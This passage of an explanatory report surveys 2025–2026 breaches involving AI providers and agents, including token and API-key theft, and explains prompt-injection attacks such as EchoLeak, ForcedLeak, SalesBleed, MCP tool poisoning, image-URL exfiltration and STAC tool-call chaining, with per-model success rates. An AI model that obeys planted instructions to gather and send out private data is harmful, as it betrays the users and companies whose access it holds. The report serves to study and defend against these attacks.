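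Customers who had asked providers not to store their prompts were also exposed. Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to keep prompts and responses routinely after processing a request. In two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some with this setting. The provider must still receive a prompt to answer it, and a thief on its servers can copy it then. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) includes the comment that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". When a prompt passes through several companies, the first may also honour the setting while the next ignores it.

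OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for a particular model), according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that some of the 125 lost the label only as a precaution. OpenRouter reported no breach of its own systems and is adopting Dragos's method for continuing tests.

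Published accounts disagree about which providers OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified the three, and it does not connect those companies' public disclosures with the removals. OpenRouter had not named them as of 1 December, so ENTER.CO's list is best treated as unconfirmed.

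According to ENTER.CO, Novita and Phala disclosed different failures. Novita said a routing error had sent some requests for models made by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November. Phala said that on 21 and 22 October an attacker had entered a server that handled requests from OpenRouter, possibly staying until 8 November, and had taken application credentials. The intrusion was close in date to the largest theft Dragos found, but that does not establish that they were the same incident.

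Together AI's leak began when a coding agent exposed a credential for one of the company's GitHub repositories. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July, including any keys that customers or their agents had put in them.

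## Theft of tokens from companies that run integrations

If the furniture company's assistant runs on the servers of the firm that sells it, the firm keeps the company's database token there, alongside the tokens of its other customers. A thief who breaks into the firm and steals the tokens can use them to read the records of hundreds of companies without attacking any of them directly.

### How one break-in reaches many customers

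Drift, a sales chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, worked inside its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where businesses keep records of their clients and sales. Software like this has to run when nobody is signed in, for example to update sales records overnight, so the company that runs it stores a refresh token for each customer.

A password and a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, do not protect the customer if someone steals that token. An employee enters both when she connects the service, and the provider does not ask for them again after it issues the token. The OAuth standard also requires software on a company's servers to present its own secret along with the refresh token. But the software needs the secret and the tokens together, so a thief who can take one can often take the other.

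*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security firm SpecterOps, describes the result as an extension of the customer's trust boundary, the line around the systems whose security a company depends on. The safety of customers' Salesforce records also depended on Salesloft's cloud account, though most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved application within Salesforce.

Attackers usually break into the integration company, collect its customers' tokens, and use them to request data from the customers' accounts. The June 2026 attack on Klue, which makes short reference sheets about competitors for sales staff, followed this sequence. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that the attackers entered Klue's internal systems with the credential of a service account, a login that belongs to a program. Huntress, a security company and Klue customer,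 said this credential was left over from an abandoned prototype. Huntress also found that the attackers added code to Klue's systems to collect the tokens, according to VPNCentral's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce CRM data through stolen OAuth tokens*.

The thieves then queried customers' Salesforce accounts through the same interface that Klue's software used. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reported nearly 1,000 requests in 15 minutes and copying that lasted more than six hours on some networks (*Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data*). Microsoft (2026) found that thieves in this and similar campaigns could copy Salesforce records in bulk without triggering the usual sign-in alarms.

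### Four thefts compared

| | Salesloft Drift (2025) | Gainsight (2025) | Context.ai and Vercel (2026) | Klue (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known route in | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's AWS account | Unconfirmed; reportedly secrets from the Drift theft | Context.ai's AWS account | A disused credential |
| Tokens | Salesforce, email and other services | Salesforce | Users' Google accounts | Salesforce, Gong, Slack, Google Drive and others |
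| Customers affected | Over 700 organisations, potentially | "A handful" with data taken, according to Gainsight | A limited number of Vercel customers | At least ten named companies |
| Time to discovery | About five months after the first entry | Possibly four weeks | Weeks after the token theft | One day |
| Data taken | Large exports of Salesforce records | Reportedly contact and licensing details | Settings and keys in customers' projects | Business contacts, price quotes, sales emails |

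Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the theft of tokens from Drift. Fewer may have lost data, because a stolen token exposes a customer even if the thief never uses it. Google Threat Intelligence Group dated the thefts from Salesforce accounts to between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. Later that month, Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported that the thieves had also gone after tokens for other services connected to Drift, and Google told customers to treat all such tokens as compromised.

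Salesloft later said that attackers had used its GitHub account from March to June, downloading code, adding a guest user and setting up automated jobs. SecurityWeek reports that they then explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems, entered Drift's AWS account and took the tokens. According to SpecterOps, they got from GitHub to AWS using deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. When CyberScoop covered Salesloft's statement, the company had not explained how the attackers first got into its GitHub account, how they moved from there to AWS, or why it stored the tokens in the cloud account.

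The Gainsight theft may have begun with the one at Drift. Gainsight makes software that helps companies keep their customers, and its applications connect to Salesforce. *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces a notice of 19 November 2025 in which Salesforce said that unusual activity through these applications might have given outsiders access to customers' data. Salesforce revoked the applications' tokens. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that the hacking group ShinyHunters used secrets stolen through Drift to take Gainsight's data. FINRA's list of warning signs gives this account a little support, because it includes a program that identifies itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", a name that investigators had also seen in the Drift campaign. However, whoever runs the program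 chooses that name, so a different group could have copied it.

FINRA advised firms to check their Salesforce logs from 23 October, four weeks before its notice. The activity may have started around then, though a cautious search would begin a little before the activity did. TechRadar reported potentially hundreds of victims, while Gainsight's chief executive knew of "only a handful" whose data the thieves had affected. Salesforce first gave Gainsight a list of three customers and later a longer one, according to Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert*. These numbers can all be right if the largest includes every customer with an exposed connection and the smallest includes only those with a confirmed loss.

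In the Vercel case, the attacker went through two companies. Context.ai, which made an AI tool for office work, found and blocked the attacker in its AWS account in March 2026. It later learned that the attacker had probably also taken some consumer users' OAuth tokens. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Context.ai's statement that the attacker appeared to have used one of these tokens to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel confirmed that the attacker took over one employee's Workspace account through Context.ai. From there the attacker reached some of Vercel's internal systems and the environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, according to the Vercel statement in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*. Any API keys among those variables could give access to accounts at other companies.

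Accounts conflict on when the intrusion at Context.ai began. An early version of Trend Micro's analysis dated it to about June 2024. TrendAI (2026) corrected the timeline on 21 April, and a later version from Trend Micro begins with an infection by Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, in about February 2026. *The Vercel breach is the Heroku/Travis CI playbook*, a blog post by Patch Day Alert, adds that a Context.ai employee had picked up the malware with cheating tools for the game Roblox, and that the security firm Hudson Rock had identified it. A February infection fits the March intrusion, but the account of the infection comes from outside researchers. The companies themselves confirm the intrusion at Context.ai and the takeover of the Vercel employee's account, and say that tokens were probably stolen.

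OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover* says that the employee had given Context.ai full read access to his Google Drive. Permission to read files does not by itself let someone take over an account, so the attacker must have had a broader permission or taken another step, perhaps using a password found in one of the files.

Klue discovered its intruder much sooner. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) dates the break-in to 11 June. Klue detected it on 12 June, disabled the tokens that day and alerted customers on 13 June. By then the thieves had copied data, including contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Huntress.

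Klue said the attackers got in through a legacy credential, according to Field Effect's summary of its statement. eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* names ten affected companies, including the security companies HackerOne, Snyk and Recorded Future. Klue had about 500 customers, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, so the ten are only the publicly named victims.

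### Services that pool keys to AI models

Developers often use models from several companies and keep the API keys for all of them in one service. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an online service for teams called Console, which stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and attaches them to each request. Poireault (2026) explains in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that team members can use the models without seeing the keys. This keeps the keys off their laptops, but a break-in at Console exposes many teams' keys at once.

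An attacker entered Console on the night of 16 October 2026 through an old system that OpenCode was about to shut down. The next day, OpenCode told affected customers that their keys might have leaked. It said they made up 1.4% of Console users, but not how many users Console had. The founder's claim of 13 million monthly users covers all of OpenCode, not just Console, and his co-founder said that the breach did not affect the coding agent. Some customers had already received bills for unauthorised use. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

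OpenCode called the incident a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It takes a great many requests, and a thief with stolen keys can charge them to someone else. The unauthorised charges are evidence that someone used the keys, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, notes that critics saw an ordinary breach and that nobody had shown what the thieves used the answers for.

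A hosting company can hold the same keys even if it offers no AI service, because its customers' applications need them to run. In August 2026, attackers stole customers' environment variables from Zeabur, a Taiwanese hosting platform. The variables included keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers lost money, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary.

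Larger companies often run their own version of Console, called a gateway, between their applications and the model providers. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, can give each team a virtual key that works only at the gateway, then make requests with the provider's real key. The company can easily cap or cancel a leaked virtual key. But the gateway needs the real keys, so an attacker who controls it can take them all.

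Microsoft investigated an attack on a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. The attackers probably used a flaw in LiteLLM's feature for testing local MCP connectors, which let them run commands on the gateway. They read the provider keys and database login from its environment, then copied the records of models and virtual keys from the database. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. In a separate attack on RAGFlow, a platform that lets models search documents, intruders changed the software to send them each provider key as a user entered it. Replacing a stolen key would not have helped if the user entered the new one into the same altered software.

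Attackers also tampered with LiteLLM itself in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an earlier mistake with an agent. The project had an experimental platform on which agents could propose code changes on GitHub. On 27 May a public settings file exposed the platform's master key. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

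On 10 October an attacker entered the platform with the key and took the GitHub token that the agents used. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave control over every repository. GitHub also treated it as proof that the owner had passed the second-factor check, even for sensitive changes that normally require a new check. The attacker then ran automated jobs that copied more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

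LiteLLM normally requires an account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. The team had relaxed the rule that week so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. The stricter rule might not have prevented this, because anyone with the owner's token could remove the rule.

The malicious version appeared on 21 October and stayed in the main public library of Python packages for less than two hours. Wiz put downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Like the download figures for MCP, this is not a count of people. The program collected cloud logins and API keys and tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026)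 reports that LiteLLM first suspected the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw. Wang's account, published a day later, attributed the break-in to the unrevoked key instead.

An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March, led to a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data. Help Net Security reports that Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. If a company's domain is in the archive, data connected with that company leaked, but the company may not have lost a working key.

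### How much of this is specific to AI

The attackers did not need to trick a language model in any of the four token thefts. The known entry points were a GitHub account, a forgotten credential and probably a password-stealing program, and the attackers then used the tokens as ordinary software would. Patch Day Alert compares the Vercel breach with a theft in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, from Heroku and Travis CI, two services that developers used to run and test their code. The thieves took tokens that gave access to customers' GitHub accounts, and GitHub confirmed that the tokens had come from the two services.

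The products mostly used their tokens for ordinary purposes too. Klue sells an AI platform, but a battlecard program without AI would also need to read a customer's sales records. A company that used no chatbots could still have lost its Salesforce data through Gainsight. Shorter-lived tokens, and tokens that work only for the software that received them, would limit such thefts whether or not the product used AI.

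*The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, makes a similar case about the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By Binance's account, the attacker used an internal AI tool to get from one engineer's computer to those of two others. The author treats this as the familiar problem of a tool with too much access, but admits to drawing that conclusion from a handful of cases.

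Agents can still increase what a thief gets from one break-in. An ordinary integration needs only the records that its function uses. The makers of an assistant that answers questions about a person's work can't predict which documents it will need, so they have a reason to ask for access to all of them. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but one employee had connected Context.ai to his work account, and it had access to every file in his Drive. Each service that a user connects also makes the assistant more useful and adds another token to the same store.

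The incidents only partly support this argument. Klue was not a general-purpose agent, yet it held tokens for at least nine outside services. LiteLLM's agents had the owner's token, although they only needed a narrow one to propose code changes. The number of victims is also a poor guide, because it depends heavily on how many customers the company had. Comparing the permissions that people give to agents with those they give to other software would be more useful.

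Model provider keys are a newer target. A thief can use one to run models at the owner's expense, even if the account holds no valuable data. Thieves similarly used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency before language models were common. The attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case wanted both the keys and the computing power.

Agents differ more clearly from ordinary integrations in the records they keep. An ordinary integration has little reason to store the full text of a user's working session, but companies that build coding agents may keep it, along with any keys that entered the model's context. Cursor had given Fireworks AI, which runs models for it, a key to a storage area containing such records, and Fireworks exposed the key in 2026. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker copied the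 records and found working credentials in some of them. The credentials came from less than 0.01% of customers, but they opened several of Cursor's own business tools. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users.

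## How planted text makes an agent leak data through permitted calls

The thieves who took tokens from Salesloft and Klue had to break into a company first. An attacker can get the same kinds of data without a break-in by planting text that an agent will read. The agent then collects private data and sends it out, using access its owner gave it for other work.

### A public post and a file of keys

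Zhao and colleagues divide the attack into three stages. In the first, parasitic ingestion, the agent fetches outside content for an ordinary task, and the planted text enters its context. In the second, privacy collection, the model follows that text and calls tools that read private data, such as local files or chat history. In the third, privacy disclosure, it passes the data as input to a tool that can reach the outside world. Zhao and colleagues also searched public MCP servers for tools that could be used in such an attack.

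In their example, a user asks for the latest posts about an academic security conference. The user's agent has connectors for social media, local files and email. The attacker has already published a post that mentions the conference so that the search will find it. The post also contains instructions for AI assistants, written to look like a routine check. The social media tool returns this post with the others.

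The model then calls the file tool to open the host's settings file, which contains the API keys for its connectors. The tool result adds the keys to the model's context. In its next call, the model emails the contents of the file to the attacker. The user gets the list of posts and sees nothing wrong.

Both calls were within the agent's permissions, so nothing stopped the agent from misusing its access to leak the keys. The attacker can then use the keys without the agent, and they keep working even if the user uninstalls the agent.

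The attacker in this example needs a place to publish text and an address to receive data. They cannot break into the host, the model or any connector, or intercept traffic. They need to know little about the victim's computer, because a host usually keeps its settings under a standard file name.

Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to two gaps in MCP. Text that a tool fetches from outside can directly influence the next tool call, and the agent's access is not limited to the tools the task requires. For example, a request for social media posts needs one tool, but the file and email tools remain available.

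### How often the attack worked

To test the attack, the researchers built ten chains from popular connectors. They published content with planted instructions and asked Cursor, a code editor set to run every call without asking for approval, to fetch it. They tried each chain ten times, and nine of the ten leaked data at least once. Overall, 36 of the 100 runs succeeded, which is a better guide to how often an attacker could expect to succeed.

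The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it through Gmail. It worked in eight of ten runs. Another chain, which printed environment variables and posted them to Slack, a workplace messaging service, worked twice. A chain that ended by creating a folder in a music collection never worked, and the researchers think its tools had too little in common for the model to combine them naturally.

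One chain used only a Microsoft 365 connector. In three runs out of ten, the agent read the planted email, listed older messages and sent them out. A single connector can therefore expose a user if it both reads and sends mail.

The researchers then ran the web, file and Gmail chain with different models in five host applications. They used three wordings of the planted text and repeated each combination five times.

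| Model | Runs that leaked data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice of model | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the model, and that each model behaves similarly in different hosts. Most of the table fits this conclusion, but GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in only 3 of 60 runs in the other four hosts.

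The two zeros are good results, but 75 failed attacks are still statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%, which may be enough for an attacker who can email thousands of people. The test also used three fixed wordings, while a real attacker can keep revising the text until it works.

Automatic approval made the attack easier, because a user who checked every call might have noticed an email to a strange address. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let the agent approve everything.

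### Where planted text gets in

Besides the inbox, an attacker can plant text in any place that strangers can write to and the agent reads. At the furniture company, this could be a document that a supplier shares, a chat channel with outside members, or a website contact form that creates records in the customer database.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated several of these routes at the Black Hat security conference, as The Decoder reports in *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. A planted ticket in Jira, a work-tracking system, led Cursor to leak API keys. Invisible text in a document led ChatGPT to leak data.

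Calendar invitations can also carry planted text. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reports Zenity's attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. When the user asked the agent to deal with an invitation, it read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker, while still giving the user the expected answer. A second attack led the agent to take passwords from the user's password manager without relying on a flaw in the password manager. Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in the browser before Zenity published its findings.

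Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which planted text remained effective when the attacker controlled only a small fraction of the input, so one bad paragraph in a long document may be enough.

Planted text can also arrive in a tool's description, which the model receives before it fetches anything. In tool poisoning, the operator of a malicious MCP server puts instructions for the model in that description. For example, the description of an exchange-rate tool might include instructions to read a private file and put its contents in the request. The user may see only the tool's name, not the instructions.

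Zhao and colleagues credit the security company Invariant Labs with first exposing the attack and two variations of it. In a shadowing attack, a description on one server changes how the model uses another server's tools. At the furniture company, a malicious tool could affect the emails that the assistant sends through an uncompromised connector.

In a rug pull, the server provides a harmless tool description when the user installs it and changes the description later. The host receives the new description the next time it requests the server's list of tools. If the host doesn't compare the two, the user's approval carries over to text the user has never seen. A host can defend against this by storing the approved description and asking the user to approve it again if it changes. That would not have stopped the fake Postmark connector, whose publisher changed the code behind the tool.

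Tool poisoning requires the attacker to get their own server onto the victim's computer or tamper with one already there. Scanners that look for malicious servers may catch this, but they would miss the theft of the settings file in the earlier example, because the social media, file and email connectors were all legitimate.

### Why displaying an image sends a request

Email is the most obvious way to send the data out, but any tool that writes somewhere the attacker can read will work. Zhao and colleagues' chains also used tools that post a chat message, create a document or add a task to a project board. A host can ask the user to approve calls like these.

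An agent can also send data out without calling a tool, by putting the data in the address of an image. A web page or chat window usually holds only an image's address, and the browser requests the picture from the server at that address. The data, such as a customer's name, can come after the name of the site. The server receives the whole address and can record it even if no picture exists.

Suppose planted text leads the assistant to write a reply containing an image whose address includes a customer's name and the value of their last order. PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products for security problems, stresses that the browser requests the image when the reply appears on the screen. The request goes to the attacker's server, which logs the address and the customer data in it.

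An ordinary link is less dangerous because the browser requests the page only if the user clicks. But many messaging services fetch a link as soon as someone posts it, to show a preview. That request sends the full address, including any data in it, to the attacker's server.

These requests come from the browser or the messaging service, so they bypass any approval screen for tool calls and don't appear in a connector's log. A company would have to look for them in its network records, where they resemble the requests for the many other images and pages its staff load.

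### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the email, documents and other work data that a user can open. On 11 June 2025 the security research group Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack that began with an email to a Copilot user. Copilot only had to read the email while answering one of the user's questions, and the user did not have to click on anything in it.

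According to Zenity, the email led Copilot to put sensitive data from its context in the address of an image. Microsoft had tried to prevent this with a content security policy, a list of sites the browser may load a page's images from. The attack got around the list by using a Microsoft domain that was on it. The user's software then requested the image automatically, sending the data with the request.

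Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and that it knew of no affected customers. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

EchoLeak attracted attention because the attacker needed only the target's email address, but the general weakness was already known. Zenity points out that its technology chief, Michael Bargury, showed at Black Hat in 2024 that ordinary interactions could make the same product leak data and send phishing messages.

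### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Many Salesforce customers use Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions to a form on a public website into records of potential customers, known as leads. In September 2025 the security company Noma Labs reported that a stranger could fill in such a form with instructions for Agentforce.

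The form's description field was a convenient place to plant instructions because it held up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). The instructions stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The agent could then collect other records. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists contact details, sales plans, internal communications and past records among the data at risk.

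In ForcedLeak, as in EchoLeak, the data left through an image address. Salesforce also had a list of sites its pages could load images from, but one domain on the list had expired. Noma's researchers bought it for $5 and received test data on their own server. The Hacker News quotes Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, calling ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce had fixes in place by 8 September. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce regained control of the expired domain. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) says Salesforce also corrected its list of permitted image sources, then introduced Trusted URLs, a filter that stops agents from producing links to domains the customer has not approved. According to PromptArmor, the filter replaces an unapproved address with a short placeholder, so the browser has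 no image to request.

Salesforce described this filter as a further layer of protection "after a successful prompt injection". It was meant to stop data from leaving, but an agent could still follow a stranger's instructions.

Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had used the flaw, according to updategamers' *Prompt injection* (2025), a copy of an article from The Register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions. This was sensible even after the fix, which blocked the route by which data leaked but did not remove any text that attackers had already planted.

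### SalesBleed in Agentforce and Slack

On 24 September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak, Zenity published SalesBleed, another set of flaws in Agentforce. Like ForcedLeak, the attack started with a Web-to-Lead form. Someone with no Salesforce account submitted a form containing instructions, and the agent followed them when an employee asked it to process the new lead.

In Zenity's test, the agent that handled leads could also read Accounts, the table of existing customers. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the researchers as saying they asked for company names and deal sizes but could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach. In a typical setup, that includes customer accounts and contacts, which the agent doesn't need to process a website enquiry.

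The agent put the data in an image address, which the Trusted URLs filter should have removed, but the filter failed to recognise some outside addresses and let them through. According to Antipov's *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Agentforce could tell the employee that it had blocked the content when the request had already gone out with the data, so the employee could reasonably conclude that the protection had worked.

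Zenity also found that data could leak through Slack. Customers can use Agentforce inside Slack, which automatically fetches links to prepare previews. When the agent's message contained the attacker's address, Slack requested the page and sent the data with the request, again without anyone clicking.

Another flaw let an outsider post messages as well as read data. Agentforce's standard action for replying to a Slack conversation could post without asking the user for approval or clearly showing who had prompted the message. Planted text in a lead could therefore make the agent post a phishing message in a company's internal channel. Staff who are suspicious of outside messages might trust one from the company's own assistant.

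The planted lead also stayed in the database after the attack. Antipov notes that each new request about it gave the instructions another chance to work.

Salesforce fixed some parts of the attack later than others. Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine dates the repair of the address filter to 18 August. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of Zenity's timeline, shows that work on Slack continued for another month. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now identified the person behind them, and on 21 September that the agent now had to ask the user before posting. Infosecurity Magazine, however, treats the 18 August repair as the fix for all the flaws.

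三村 found no CVE entry for SalesBleed and no public report of real abuse. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance. The data left in what looked like a request for an image or a link preview, so a company could have lost records this way without noticing.

### What address filters leave open

The address filters in these products were useful. After September 2025, Trusted URLs would have removed any ordinary unapproved address an attacker used. To get data out through an image, Zenity had to find a mistake in the filter, which Salesforce could correct without changing how the agent worked.

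But a list of approved domains works only if the assumptions behind it hold. Salesforce's original list relied on each domain still belonging to the same owner. EchoLeak exploited the assumption that an approved domain could not help data reach an outsider. In SalesBleed, the filter and the software that made the request treated some addresses differently. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

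An attacker can also leak data without using a web address. Claw Times, which summarises reporting by VentureBeat and CSO Online, describes an attack called PipeLeak that the security company Capsule found after Salesforce introduced Trusted URLs. A planted instruction led Agentforce to look up customer records and email them to an outsider, with no apparent limit on the amount. The filter checked the agent's links, but the attack used an email tool the agent was allowed to use. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific case and made human approval the default for email actions.

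Approval prevents a leak only if the software waits for the user's answer before sending anything. Antipov reports a September 2026 flaw in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, that could let data leave before the user approved it. The user also has to notice if a message contains a few customer records or is going to an unfamiliar recipient.

Salesforce could have reduced the damage from SalesBleed earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Zenity thinks the danger arises when an agent reads records submitted by outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. A company can remove one of these abilities, or use software that tracks private data and blocks it from leaving. An address filter, by contrast, has to judge every address correctly. If the Agentforce agent had been able to read only the lead it was processing, planted text could have sent the attacker only what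 someone had typed into that form.

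## Permitted calls that add up to an unauthorised change or payment

Planted text can also lead an agent to change something. In SalesBleed, for example, an outsider could make Agentforce post in a company's Slack. An agent might also overwrite a record, delete a file or pay the wrong person. An address filter doesn't prevent this, because the harm doesn't depend on sending data to an outside site.

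Each service checks the credential one call at a time and has no information about what the agent has just done in another service. A sequence of calls can therefore pass every check and still do something nobody at the company authorised.

### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose Calder Joinery supplies the furniture company with table legs, so its record in the database includes a bank account number. An email arrives in Calder Joinery's name with an invoice for £4,200. The company did order the table legs, and the amount is right, but a fraudster sent the email. It says Calder Joinery has changed banks and gives a new account number.

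The manager asks the assistant to enter the morning's invoices. The assistant reads the email, finds that the account number differs from the one in the database, and updates the record. On Friday she asks it to pay the bills that are due. It looks up each supplier's account and sends the payments, including £4,200 to the fraudster.

| Call | Credential | Why the service allowed it | What nobody checked |
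|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email (Tuesday) | Email access token | The scope covers reading the inbox | Whether Calder Joinery sent the email |
| Change the account number (Tuesday) | Database access token | The scope covers editing records | Whether Calder Joinery had confirmed the change by phone |
| Look up the account number (Friday) | A new database access token | The scope covers reading records | Where the number came from |
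| Pay £4,200 (Friday) | Payment API key | The key permits payments to any account | Whether the company had paid this account before |

A genuine supplier that had changed banks would send much the same email. The message contains no strange command for a filter to find, and the model does what a hurried bookkeeper might do. The only thing wrong with the email is its false claim, which the assistant can't detect from the text.

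Once the false account number is in the database, it looks like the company's own data. Tuesday's email is probably no longer in the model's context on Friday, so even a cautious model would see only the altered record. Ordinary accounting software would also pay the wrong account. If the manager has to approve the payments, she may see a familiar name and the right amount and approve them.

The database log might show that the assistant changed the account number on Tuesday, but the change looks like any other permitted edit. To connect it to Friday's payment, someone would have to compare the records of three services, or the host would have to record where the account number came from.

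*AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, gives replacing a payment's recipient as an example of financial harm. Thirty-nine of its 181 tasks with planted text involve financial work such as bank transfers and bill processing.

### Three requests that destroy a document

In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive contains everything. Next, the user says that the disk is nearly full and asks the agent to delete all ZIP files, saying they are "usually just temporary downloads". This third call destroys the last copy of the document.

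A permission check on that call would correctly confirm that the user may delete ZIP files. To catch the problem, a check would have to account for the fact that one of the archives held the only copy of an important document, which depends on the two earlier calls.

Li and colleagues use the term Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC) for chains in which only the last call is harmful. In the invoice fraud, the damaging change comes earlier, and the last call is a routine payment.

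The researchers automated the attack using several language models. GPT-4.1 plans a chain of two to six calls, and a second copy runs each call in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail. Another model then writes user messages that would naturally lead to every call except the last. This produces an invented conversation in which the agent appears to have already cooperated. The researchers give this conversation to the agent they are testing, and GPT-4.1, acting as the attacker, has up to three messages to get the agent to make the final call. Another copy of GPT-4.1 judges whether the attack succeeded.

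The team produced 483 cases this way, in settings that included banking, travel, office work and web browsing, and tested them on agents built with eight models, including GPT-4.1, two Llama models and three Mistral models. On average, the attack had succeeded in 80.0% of cases after the first message and 91.2% after the third. Seven of the eight agents ended above 90%. Magistral-Small ended at 77.8%, but it seldom refused, and Li and colleagues attribute its lower rate to failure at some of the tasks. For every agent, fewer than 4% of responses were refusals in which the agent recognised a malicious purpose.

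### The conditions behind the 91.2%

The STAC attacker types directly to the agent and could be someone who has taken over an employee's account or who shares an agent with the victim. The sender of a fake invoice can only put text where the agent will read it, and Li and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

The attacker also knows which tools the agent has and what data the agent can reach. For example, the attacker can name the patent application in its first request, while a stranger would have to find out that the file exists.

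The invented conversation also helps the attack, because the agent has no chance to refuse the earlier steps. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could invent one too, since some agent software accepts a log of earlier messages as context. Where the software keeps its own history, the attacker would have to get the agent to take each step.

The chain also explains only part of the attack's success. On 390 of the cases, the researchers compared the full attack with a single message that asked for the same final result. The full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time and the single message 72.8%. Part of the gap may come from extra attempts, because the full attack had up to three messages to obtain the last call.

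The figures may also be higher because the researchers kept only chains that worked in the simulation and used the same model to plan the attacks and judge the results. They ran each test once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

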